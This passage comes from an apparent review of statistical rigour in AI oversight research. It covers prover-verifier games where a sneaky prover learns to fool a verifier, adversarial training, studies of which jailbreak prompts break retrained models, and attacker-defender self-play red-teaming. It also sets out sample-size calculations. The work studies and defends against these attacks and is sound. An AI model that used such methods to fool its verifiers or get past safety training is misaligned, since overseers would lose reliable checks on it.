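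This dependence makes a steady trend weaker evidence that training had an effect. If training had no effect and each round's score were an independent random draw, the chance of five scores each being higher than the last would be 1 in 120. If each score were instead the previous one plus a random change, equally likely to go up or down, the chance would be 1 in 16. Even a real trend in one sequence is only one observation of how such sequences behave.

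Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new solutions at the main verifier size by checking whether robustness increased over the rounds, so they partly selected for the increase they report at that size. They then used the same mix at other sizes, which makes those results more convincing. Training went much the same way when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. It became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not grow more robust. They suspect that size caused these two failures, but they can't rule out poor settings or, without repeated runs, unlucky seeds.

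Another problem is that training could stop while the verifier still has weaknesses. OpenAI describes stopping once the sneaky prover can no longer fool the verifier, but the sneaky prover could also fail because its own training went badly. If an attack has a 50% chance of finding an existing weakness, a single attack will miss it half the time, while five independent attacks will all miss it only about 3% of the time. The paper's separate attacks, which used new sneaky provers trained with three different rewards, reduce this risk.

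### The accuracy cost of legible solutions

The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the correctness-only model's at 80%. This gap is called the "legibility tax".

The tax may be smaller than 20 points. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read. Their prover also had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it.

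Kim and Lee separate solving a problem from making the solution easy to check. They first train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it. A faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, even when it is wrong, while a sneaky translator argues for an incorrect answer. Kim and Lee prove that in the verifier-first version of this game, the equilibria are exactly those with a faithful translator and a complete and sound verifier.

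The solver and translators were Llama-2-7B models, the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, and training ran for eight rounds. The paper reports no seeds, number of runs or uncertainty intervals. The intervals below are calculated from the 1,024 test problems and don't include variation between training runs.

| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% | 7.8–11.4% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% | 54.0–60.0% |
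| Solver with translator | 56.9% | 53.9–59.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% | 19.8–24.8% |

The translator's accuracy is almost guaranteed, because its prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to finish with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee did no human study to test whether its solutions are easier to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently, which makes it risky to assume that people can follow a solution because it has a high verifier score.

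Kim and Lee's own example gives some reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The faithful translator's final version calculates 126 for today and gives 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The sneaky version follows the same steps but gives 126 as the answer. The faithful solution is shorter than it was in the first round, but it omits the only step that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.

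The evidence for stable training is also weak. Kim and Lee show curves for only the first two of the eight rounds. The faithful translator learned to preserve the answer, and the sneaky one took longer to succeed in the second round than in the first. With only two rounds, the second would take longer half the time by chance.

### A partial reproduction

The last row of the table shows Kim and Lee's attempt to reproduce the ordinary game, which supports part of the original finding. The single prover was much less accurate than the solver, and its accuracy began to fall partway through a round, as Kirchner and colleagues also saw. But the prover kept only about a quarter of the solver's gain over the original model, compared with half in the OpenAI experiment.

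The difference could have many causes. Kim and Lee used other models, prompts and learning algorithms, changed the verifier's training objective, rescaled the reward, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They stopped in the fourth round because the sneaky prover could not match the helpful prover's scores. They also acknowledge that the single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which might explain much of its lower accuracy. Letting it reason privately first would be a fairer test of whether a separate translator helps.

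No full independent reproduction of the human result seems to have appeared.

### Changing the training rule

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several versions of the game on a different task, in which a verifier decides whether a Python program is correct. Half the programs contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. In each of eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned each model from scratch on its successful conversations so far. The two best formats, which let the verifier question one or two provers, improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

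They state that their error bars show one standard deviation across ten seeds. In their appendix, they confirm ten training seeds for a simpler graph-comparison task, but for the programming task they mention only ten sampled conversations per program, so it is unclear whether the programming results come from ten complete training runs.

The comparison also depended on the training rule. Because the verifier learned only from conversations in which its verdict was correct, an early tendency to reject programs could reinforce itself. For example, suppose the verifier accepts 20% of correct programs and 5% of faulty ones. Out of 100 programs, half of them correct, it correctly accepts 10 and correctly rejects 47.5 on average, so 83% of its new training examples are rejections.

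Hammond and Adam-Day reduced the verifier's tendency to reject by replacing some of its verdicts with the true answers. The verifier trained alone then became much more accurate, while the other formats changed only slightly, in both directions, so their 11% advantage over it must have shrunk considerably. Debate, which had shown the same tendency, improved particularly on the programs that the verifier always misjudged. Running ten seeds under the original training rule could have given a precise estimate of the advantage without revealing that it depended largely on that rule.

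### What a rerun should change

A rerun has to repeat the whole sequence. Restarting from the third round with a new seed would keep the tricks found in the first two, and so would probably understate how much sequences differ. To measure how reliable the recipe is, an experimenter would hold the reward, model sizes, mixing rule, training length and test problems fixed, and redraw three things:

- **The prover's seed**, which affects the solutions it samples and therefore the tricks it discovers.
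- **The verifier's initialisation and data order.** Since the verifier returns to the same starting point every round, a blind spot there could last through the entire sequence.
- **The split of problems** between the two players, which decides which mistakes the verifier can learn from.

Redrawing all three together is the simplest way to estimate the total spread. Combining several splits with several seeds, as Sahu and Pandey did for computer-use agents, would also show where the spread comes from. Either way, the experimenter should calculate the trend over rounds separately for each sequence, then compare the trends.

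The finished verifiers should also judge helpful solutions from other sequences, which would expose any private conventions like those of the Hanabi agents. People should judge provers from several sequences too.

Outsiders can't repeat the OpenAI experiment exactly because its models are not public. It is more practical to start with Kim and Lee's experiment, which has publicly available models and code.

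## Adversarial training for robustness and safety

A sneaky prover improves a verifier by finding its mistakes. Adversarial training applies the same idea to models in general. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the goal as minimising the worst loss an opponent can cause:

> min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

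Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. The model's weights are θ, and the loss L is high when the model is wrong. S is the set of changes δ that the opponent may make. In many image experiments, the opponent may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change a person would barely notice.

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Researchers cannot solve either exactly for a neural network, so they approximate both. The usual attack on images, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random allowed change and repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, returning to the nearest allowed change if a step goes too far. The model then trains on the altered images.

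### Why the score depends on the opponent

A robustness score is the model's accuracy under attack, so it depends on how good the attack is. Suppose some allowed change would fool a classifier on 60 of 100 images, but the tester's attack finds only 45 of those changes. The classifier then scores 55%, although its worst-case accuracy is 40%. A test can overstate robustness by missing weaknesses, but it can't understate it, because every successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Stronger tests have often overturned reports of robustness.

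The choice of test can also change how methods compare. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tried stopping the attack early when creating training examples from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Test | Ordinary training | Attacks stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 82.5% | 86.6% |
| PGD with ten steps | 53.6% | 53.2% |
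| AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks | 48.5% | 46.0% |

A team that tested only with PGD would conclude that the trick raises ordinary accuracy by four points with almost no loss of robustness. Testing with AutoAttack shows that it lowers robustness by 2.5 points.

### What image classifiers showed about settings

By 2020, researchers had published many improvements on PGD training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that stopping the original method at the right time matched the gains of almost all of them. Over 200 passes through CIFAR-10, the error rate under attack fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4%, even as the model kept improving on its training images. TRADES, a leading newer method, had reported 43.4%, but it also depended on early stopping. Its error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end.

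They chose the best checkpoint by its score on the test images, which makes the 43.2% error somewhat too low. But luck can't explain most of the 8.2-point improvement. The error varied by only about 0.4 points over the last five passes, and with that much variation, the best of 200 checkpoints would beat the average by about 1.1 points by chance. The 0.4 is the only spread they report for the result, and it measures variation at the end of one run, not across seeds.

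Pang and colleagues showed that the comparison with TRADES had another problem. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, was 0.0002 in TRADES but 0.0005 in Rice and colleagues' work. Together with two other small implementation differences, this changed accuracy under attack by about 5 points. The choice of weight decay alone could lower it by more than 7 points. Of 21 published methods that Pang and colleagues examined, four used 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005.

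Rice and colleagues were right that early stopping could match the newer methods' published scores, but this doesn't prove that those methods add nothing, because an unsuitable weight decay could have hidden a real advantage. When TRADES was retrained with better settings, it achieved the best result up to then on the AutoAttack benchmark.

Gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training mattered less, changing accuracy under PGD by at most 0.3 points. The effect of one setting can also depend on another. For a larger network, accuracy ranged from 50.2% to 56.6% across four batch sizes, but only from 54.9% to 56.6% when the learning rate changed in proportion to batch size. The tables give one score per setting and don't show how much scores vary between seeds, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

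### Language models with different weaknesses

For language models, the set of possible attacks is much harder to define. People can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, and another model usually classifies each response as a failure or not. If this judge misclassifies refusals as compliance, it can make the tested model look less safe than it is. The rule that a weak test can only overestimate safety therefore holds only if the scoring is correct.

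In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether repeating a model's training would reproduce its weaknesses. They started with 25 data recipes (different selections of pretraining text). For each recipe, they took three pretrained models that differed in their initial weights and the order of their data. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models with a billion parameters each.

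Every model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 prompts that disguised a harmful request. The team calculated how often each prompt got past each model, then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise. The table also shows what happened to "reliable" failures, meaning prompts that worked on a model at least 90% of the time. For the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model, the last column compares their success on the other.

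| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable failures that were also reliable on the other model | Success of the best tenth of prompts, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% | 99% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 61% | 93% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% | 92% |

A new pretraining run changed the pattern of failures considerably, and different data changed it only a little more. The 95% intervals across recipes are narrow (0.982 to 0.985 for the first correlation and 0.804 to 0.817 for the second). Fixing the seed made the pattern only slightly more repeatable. When the team repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on other hardware and software, the correlation was only 0.844. It was 0.851 for two repetitions on the same hardware, so small differences in how graphics processors round numbers may be enough to produce a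 noticeably different model.

The title slightly overstates the result, because most weaknesses changed in strength without disappearing. Only about 0.2% of prompts worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on another trained with the same recipe. The ranking of attacks was less stable. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs of models from one pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs.

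The classifier that judged the responses counted 52.8% as failures on average. After checking a sample by hand, the team estimated the true rate at 27.8%, with an interval of 23.0% to 32.4%. The overcounting doesn't seem to have created the main pattern, since human labels for four of the models still showed pairs from the same pretraining run to be more alike, by 0.156 (0.036 to 0.294).

### The same average with different failures

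Two models can have the same average failure rate but fail on different prompts. Suppose model A fails on prompts 1 to 30 out of 100, and model B fails on prompts 13 to 42. Both have a failure rate of 30%, but they share only 18 failures. A developer who fixed all of A's failures, then applied the same fixes to B, would miss 12 of B's.

The correlation can also be high when the averages differ. If every prompt worked ten percentage points more often on B than on A, the correlation would be perfect even though B was clearly less safe.

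In the study by Chang and colleagues, twelve models from the main recipe had average failure rates between 46% and 52%, as measured by the classifier, even though models from different pretraining runs correlated at only 0.81. Across all recipes, the average failure rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between repetitions of the safety training, so a single model's average estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.4 points. When the team ranked two recipes using one model from each, the ranking disagreed with the one based on six-model averages 23% of the time.

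### Predictions that failed

The team recorded its predictions before each experiment. Several were wrong.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing the data recipe matters at least as much as changing the pretraining run | The recipe lowered the correlation by 0.03 and the run by 0.17 |
| The effect of sharing a pretraining run shrinks steadily as models grow | 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million, 0.171 at a billion |
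| Models from one pretraining run correlate above 0.811 even after safety training on different data | 0.558 |
| The replacement safety data leaves models more vulnerable | For the main recipe, the classifier's failure rate fell from 49% to 25% |
| Refusing when either of two models refuses removes at least 1.5 times as many reliable failures if the two come from different pretraining runs | 1.28 times (1.21 to 1.35) |

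The third failure limits the main conclusion. Changing the safety data altered the pattern of failures more than changing the pretraining run did, so the correlation of 0.984 applies only to models that saw the same safety examples in a different order. Most of the drop in correlation came from the WildJailbreak test prompts, and the team had removed WildJailbreak examples from the training data. On the other source of test prompts, models from one pretraining run still correlated at 0.821.

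The team also missed its own targets when it tried to reproduce published models. In one pretraining rerun, a standard measure of prediction error differed from the original by up to 4.7%, while the team's limit was 1%.

All 150 models were trained on fixed examples. If the attacker is trained too, its randomness affects which examples the defender trains on, so repeating the safety training would probably change the defender's weaknesses more than it did here.

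### Training the attacker and defender together

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. The model rewrites a request as the attacker, then responds to it as the defender. A classifier checks whether the response is harmful and whether the defender refused. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the defender loses reward for refusing those, so it can't win by refusing everything.

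In an idealised version of the game between attacker and defender, the defender provably responds safely to every prompt at equilibrium. If one prompt still produced an unsafe response, the attacker would send it every time, and the defender could do better by always refusing. Here, a response is safe if the reward model scores it as safe. The proof also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, since the attacker and defender can instead cycle through strategies.

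The main baseline trained the defender alone on a fixed set of prompts. Both Self-RedTeam and this baseline also used examples of ordinary conversation to keep the model helpful. The table shows how many points Self-RedTeam lowered the attack success rate compared with this baseline on four sets of disguised harmful prompts. A negative number means the baseline was safer.

| Starting model | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN |
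|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.6 | 5.5 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 2.3 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without its original safety training | 19.2 | 11.3 | 3.9 | 5.6 |

Self-RedTeam clearly did best on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the requests that the attacker rewrote during training. On HarmBench and DAN, it had little or no advantage except with the last model. Without the conversation examples, Self-RedTeam beat the corresponding baseline on all four tests for every Qwen model, by about 4 to 28 points, but both methods made the models much worse at ordinary conversation.

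### How many runs support the advantage

Liu and colleagues averaged their training curves over three runs and plotted 95% intervals, but reported no intervals in their main tables. For the last model in the table, an appendix gives a WildJailbreak attack success rate of 24.0% ± 8.1 points over eight checkpoints. At least two of these checkpoints are from about the same training step but behave differently, so they probably come from separate runs.

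If 8.1 is the standard deviation and the baseline varied equally, the 19.2-point lead has an interval of roughly 11 to 28 points with eight runs of each method. With three runs each, the interval would extend about 18 points either way and would include zero for each of the other four models. However, Self-RedTeam did better than the baseline on WildJailbreak with all five models, which would happen one time in 32 if neither method were better and the five comparisons were independent. The advantage is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

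It is less clear that the advantage comes from an attacker that adapts. The appendix suggests that the baseline trained on plain requests, while Self-RedTeam also trained on requests rewritten to disguise them and used 50% more examples in total. Training on disguised requests might have helped by itself. One could test this by saving the attacks from one Self-RedTeam run and training a new defender on them as a fixed dataset.

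Three automated attack methods that were not used in training, X-Teaming, PAIR and AutoDAN, all succeeded less often against each of the three Qwen models after Self-RedTeam. With PAIR, for example, the success rate against the 7B model fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. Some of the other improvements are inconclusive. X-Teaming's success rate against the same model fell from 88% to 80%, but the test covered only 50 harmful behaviours, so the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −6 to 22 points. These tests also compared Self-RedTeam with the original models and not with the baseline, so they support adversarial training in general more than they support training against an attacker that learns.

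### Does the attacker stay varied?

A defender learns little from an attacker that keeps using the same tactic. Liu and colleagues classified about 250 attacks from each method by tactic. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, compared with 30% for the most common tactic in Self-RedTeam.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their attacker became less varied even though the defender was also learning, so a learning defender is evidently not enough by itself to prevent this. Two recent remedies didn't solve the problem, and the team warns that its defender may be less robust to unfamiliar attacks. Several differences between the experiments could have affected the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues used separate models, a different learning algorithm and an attacker that had already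 trained against a fixed defender. Their attacker also worked from at most a few hundred harmful requests, while Liu and colleagues sampled 26,000 harmful and harmless prompts.

Using one model as both attacker and defender can weaken the attacker in another way. Liu and colleagues found that their Llama attacker refused to write an attack 25% of the time, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen attackers. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, predicted this kind of failure and trained two separate models instead. They also changed the attacker's goal. An attacker that wins whenever the defender does badly can succeed by provoking gibberish, so theirs wins only if the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful.

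Paulus and colleagues report a better balance of safety and helpfulness than Self-RedTeam achieved with Qwen2.5-7B. We can't tell from that comparison how much of the improvement came from separating the models, because the reward and the learning algorithm also changed. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Paulus's team also found training unstable with GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. Bullwinkel's team got GRPO to work by first training the attacker in stages. As with weight decay in image classifiers, a method may appear to fail because of the settings used with it.

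Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their attackers on three models that were not used in training. This tests whether an attacker has learned more than the particular weaknesses of the model it trained against. The equivalent test for a defender would use attackers from other training runs, much like cross-play between Hanabi agents.

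## How many runs, questions and judges an experiment needs

Many of the comparisons described so far had too few runs, questions or judges to be conclusive. Researchers can usually predict this before an experiment by choosing the smallest difference they care about, estimating how much scores vary, and calculating the chance of detecting that difference. Statisticians call this chance the experiment's power, and the usual target is 80%.

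### Training runs per method

Suppose a team trains n runs with each of two methods, and the scores have a run-to-run standard deviation of σ under both. Each method's average score has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/n and a standard error of σ√(2/n).

At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But an estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true difference, Δ, therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

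> n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

The first three rows below use Verma's standard deviation of 5 points. The costs assume $250 per run, the figure mentioned earlier for a small debate experiment.

| Run-to-run standard deviation | Difference to detect | Runs per method | Total runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 points | 16 | 32 | $8,000 |
| 5 points | 3 points | 44 | 88 | $22,000 |
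| 5 points | 2 points | 99 | 198 | $49,500 |
| 1 point | 2 points | 6 | 12 | $3,000 |

For the last row, the formula gives only four runs, but it assumes that the team already knows σ. In practice the team has to estimate σ from the same few runs, so the threshold for the observed difference must be higher than 1.96 standard errors. This correction raises the number of runs from four to about six. In the other rows it adds only about one run per method.

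Testing several methods further increases the number of runs needed. A team that compares four debate formats with one baseline has four chances of a false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by four. Each comparison then needs about 42% more runs, so 16 per method becomes 23.

Estimating the share of a gap that a method recovers takes more runs than estimating a simple difference, because the share depends on three noisy scores rather than two. Suppose RLVR beats the baseline by 5 points, debate recovers half of that gap, and σ is 1 point. Estimating the share to within 20 percentage points then takes about six runs of each method. If σ is 2 points, it takes about 24 runs of each.

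### Estimating the spread from a pilot

Testing a claim of a 2-point difference could cost $3,000 or $49,500 depending on σ, which few oversight teams have measured. A pilot study can estimate σ, but the estimate from a small pilot can be badly wrong.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) works through an example in which the true difference is 0.9 standard deviations. With the correct σ, the calculation gives 17 runs per method, slightly fewer than the formula above would give, because the example tests for a difference in one direction only. If a pilot underestimates σ by 40%, the calculation gives only seven runs per method, and an experiment of that size would detect the difference just under half the time. About one in six five-run pilots underestimates σ by at least that much.

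Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs of each method, and then more runs than the calculation gives. With 20 runs, the 95% interval for σ extends from about 24% below the estimate to 46% above it. But 20 pilot runs of each of two methods would cost $10,000, more than the whole experiment in the first row of the table. The team can waste less by counting the pilot runs towards the final comparison. This has little effect on the false-positive rate if the team uses the pilot only to measure the spread, and doesn't stop early because one method is ahead.

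"How Many Random Seeds?" compares two versions of the algorithm DDPG and shows why a null result from a few runs is weak evidence of no difference. One version explored by adding noise to the agent's actions, the other by adding noise to the network's weights. With five runs of each, the difference was not significant (p = 0.1), but the calculated chance of missing a real difference of the observed size was 51%. With ten runs of each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

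### Reducing the spread

Because n depends on σ², a smaller spread greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Verma found that σ was about three times smaller when a model used a 4-bit number format instead of a 16-bit one, which cut the required runs from 56 to about seven. This helps only if a conclusion about the 4-bit version is useful.

Training both methods on the same batches of data can also help. In Sahu and Pandey's hardest computer-use task, the choice of batch alone produced a standard deviation of 26 points in the scores. If a poor batch lowers both methods' scores by a similar amount, comparing the methods batch by batch removes most of its effect. Using the same seed numbers for both methods is less likely to help, because the two training processes soon diverge.

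### When one run is enough

One run can prove that something is possible. If a critic learns to fool the judge in a single training run, and the transcripts show how, then the training recipe can produce such a critic. The run doesn't show that the recipe usually does, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate of only 3%.

A single run of each method can also be enough when the difference is far larger than any plausible spread between runs. If runs of each method have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, so it has to exceed about 2.8σ to be significant. If σ is 5 points, the lead has to exceed about 14 points. With only one run of each method, σ has to be estimated from other, similar experiments. If σ were 36 points, as in Sahu and Pandey's search-filter task, even a lead of 100 points would barely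 be enough.

Showing that a failure is rare takes many runs. If every run has a 10% chance of failing, 29 runs will all succeed about 5% of the time. So a team needs 29 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. It needs 59 for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. At $250 each, 299 runs would cost about $75,000. Automated tests for failures during training may be a better use of that money.

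### Questions

The same reasoning gives the number of test questions needed to compare two finished models. Suppose one is right 70% of the time and the other 75%. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for the first model and 0.1875 for the second. If each model gets its own questions, the number per model is

> 2.80² × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

If both models answer the same questions, only the questions on which their results differ help determine which is better. Suppose the better model alone is right on 10% of questions and the other alone on 5%, so their results differ on 15%. The variance of the difference on one question is then 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475, and about 470 shared questions are enough. The saving depends on how often the models agree. If their results differed on 30% of questions, with the same 5-point gap in accuracy, the team would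 need about 930.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a more general formula, which also covers repeated answers:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / Δ²

Here σ²_A and σ²_B are the sampling variances of models A and B, which answer each question K_A and K_B times. ω² measures how much the models' relative ability varies from question to question. More answers reduce the sampling terms but not ω². In the paper's example, an experiment with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten.

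Another example in the paper gives 969 as the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference, but the calculation contains a small arithmetic mistake. Two scores with variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 have a difference with a variance of 1/12, not 1/9, so about 730 questions would be enough. The paper's advice to write at least 1,000 questions for a new test is still sensible, since many models will differ by less than 3 points.

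Small tests are particularly risky for choosing between checkpoints, because the top-scoring checkpoint is often just the luckiest one. Verma describes a search agent that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500.

### Another run or more questions?

The σ in the formula for training runs is the spread of the measured scores, so it includes some evaluation noise. If every run answers the same Q questions once, then

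> σ² = run variance + V/Q

where V is the run-by-question variance and sampling variance for a single question.

Let C be the cost of training a run and c the cost of testing it on one question. The team gets the most precise comparison for its money when

> Q = √( (C/c) × (V / run variance) )

In Reveron-Fonseca's ball-finding experiment, the run variance was 32 squared points and V was about 1,500. Given those variances, the best number of questions is about 1,100 if training costs $250 per run and each question costs one cent. Testing would then cost $11 per run, and evaluation noise would make up only 4% of σ². A team that already has 1,100 questions should spend any extra money on training another model. This calculation assumes that the claim is only about the chosen questions. A claim that extends to new questions may require testing more than 1,100.

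### Several answers to the same question

Training runs often produce many rollouts, or complete attempts, for each question. Eight rollouts on each of 1,000 questions give 8,000 results, but these contain less information than results on 8,000 different questions, because a model that gets one rollout right will probably get the others on that question right too.

If there are k rollouts per question and any two have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor of

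> 1 + (k − 1)r

With k = 8 and r = 0.5, the factor is 4.5, so the 8,000 rollouts are equivalent to about 1,800 independent results. Four rollouts per question would give the equivalent of 1,600, and even an unlimited number would give only 2,000. If the experiment compares two methods, r should be the correlation between the differences in their scores, which may be much lower if the same questions are hard for both methods.

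Questions can resemble each other too, for example when several are about the same story. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error tripled when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions. Debate experiments on the stories in QuALITY could have the same problem, although Michael and colleagues found little sign of it in theirs.

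### Human judges

The correction also works for human judges, with k as the number of verdicts from each person. If judges are right 70% of the time with debate and 60% with consultancy, detecting the difference takes about 350 independent verdicts per format. The table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.1 between verdicts from the same judge, which would mean that judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

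| Verdicts per judge | Judges per format | Verdicts per format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 350 |
| 4 | 115 | 460 |
| 8 | 75 | 600 |
| 20 | 51 | 1,020 |

Taking one verdict from each judge requires the fewest verdicts in total, but the team has to recruit and train many more judges. Four to eight verdicts per judge is often a reasonable compromise. With fewer than 35 judges per format, no number of verdicts is enough. If judges are as similar as those in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, r is close to zero and a smaller panel is enough.

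A team can also have each judge use both formats, on different questions and in random order. A careful judge then raises the scores of both formats, so differences in general skill mostly cancel, but differences in how much debate helps each judge remain.

Adding judges doesn't make up for a lack of questions. Liu and colleagues had 369 judges but only four detective stories, and more judges would not have shown how debate works on other stories. Similarly, eight votes from one model all come from the same judge, so they don't increase the number of judges.

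### Which interval to report

The right interval depends on what a repetition of the experiment would change.

| Comparison | Suitable 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Training methods, with fewer than about 20 runs each | t interval over the runs' average scores |
| Training methods, with more runs and a claim about new questions | Bootstrap that resamples runs and questions |
| One fixed model on up to a few hundred questions | Wilson or Bayesian interval |
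| Two fixed models on the same small set of questions | Bayesian interval for paired results |
| Human judges who each give several verdicts | t interval over the judges' average scores |

A t interval treats each run's average as one observation, however many questions the run includes. For a single method, the interval is the mean ± t × s/√n, where n is the number of runs, s is the measured standard deviation across runs, and t depends on n. For a 95% interval, t is close to 1.96 with many runs, but it is 2.78 with five and 4.30 with three. In *Phantom Gains*, three self-training runs changed accuracy on AIME by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points, which gives a mean of 0.8 and an interval of −5.1 to 6.8.

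*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) recommends comparing two methods with Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both methods' scores have the same spread. In the paper's simulations, the test was more reliable than most alternatives when scores did not follow a normal distribution, though its false-positive rate could reach about 10% when one method's scores were heavily skewed. The paper suggests a stricter significance threshold, such as 1%, when in doubt.

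Scores often don't follow a normal distribution. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the sets of scores passed a test for normality. With 100 runs, such a test can detect departures too small to matter, but some were severe. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, and the failed runs scored more than one standard deviation from the mean.

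Tanaka and Mahmood also warn against using a confidence interval to describe how much runs vary. The interval measures uncertainty in the average, so it shrinks as runs accumulate, even though the proportion of failures stays the same. They prefer the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. That works with 100 runs, but with ten there is a 60% chance that none comes from the worst 5%. A team with ten runs should show all ten scores.

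### Resampling runs and questions

A bootstrap like the one Arcadia Alignment used can also cover training runs. A researcher would:

1. draw whole runs at random, with replacement, separately for each method;
2. draw questions at random, with replacement, and use the same draw for both methods;
3. recalculate the difference between the methods;
4. repeat this several thousand times and report the middle 95% of the results.

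If several questions share a story, the second step should draw whole stories. *The MultiBERTs* used this kind of calculation to get the result in which p rose to 0.132.

Bootstrapping fails with very few runs. If there are three, one resample in 27 repeats the lowest score three times, and another repeats the highest. Each is more than 2.5% of resamples, so the "95%" interval for the average extends from the lowest score to the highest. For *Phantom Gains* it would be −1.5 to 3.3, less than half the width of the t interval. If scores are symmetrical around the true average, all three will fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval will contain the true average only 75% of the time.

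Researchers disagree about how many runs a bootstrap interval needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that bootstrap intervals worked well with ten runs on a set of 26 Atari games but were too narrow with three. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs, although their 2018 paper sets the minimum at 20.

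The Atari result probably doesn't apply to debate training. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, so ten runs per game meant 260 independently trained agents. A debate experiment with ten runs produces only ten models, however many questions it tests them on. With fewer than 20 runs, a reasonable alternative is to add the squared standard errors across runs and across questions, take the square root, and multiply by the t value for the number of runs to get the half-width of the interval. This interval will usually be slightly too wide.

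Agarwal and colleagues also recommend summarising scores with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median, which they found required 50 to 100 runs on the Atari games. The interquartile mean is good for comparing typical performance, but it could be a bad choice in safety work, because if a quarter of the runs collapse, it leaves out exactly those runs.

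### Small tests

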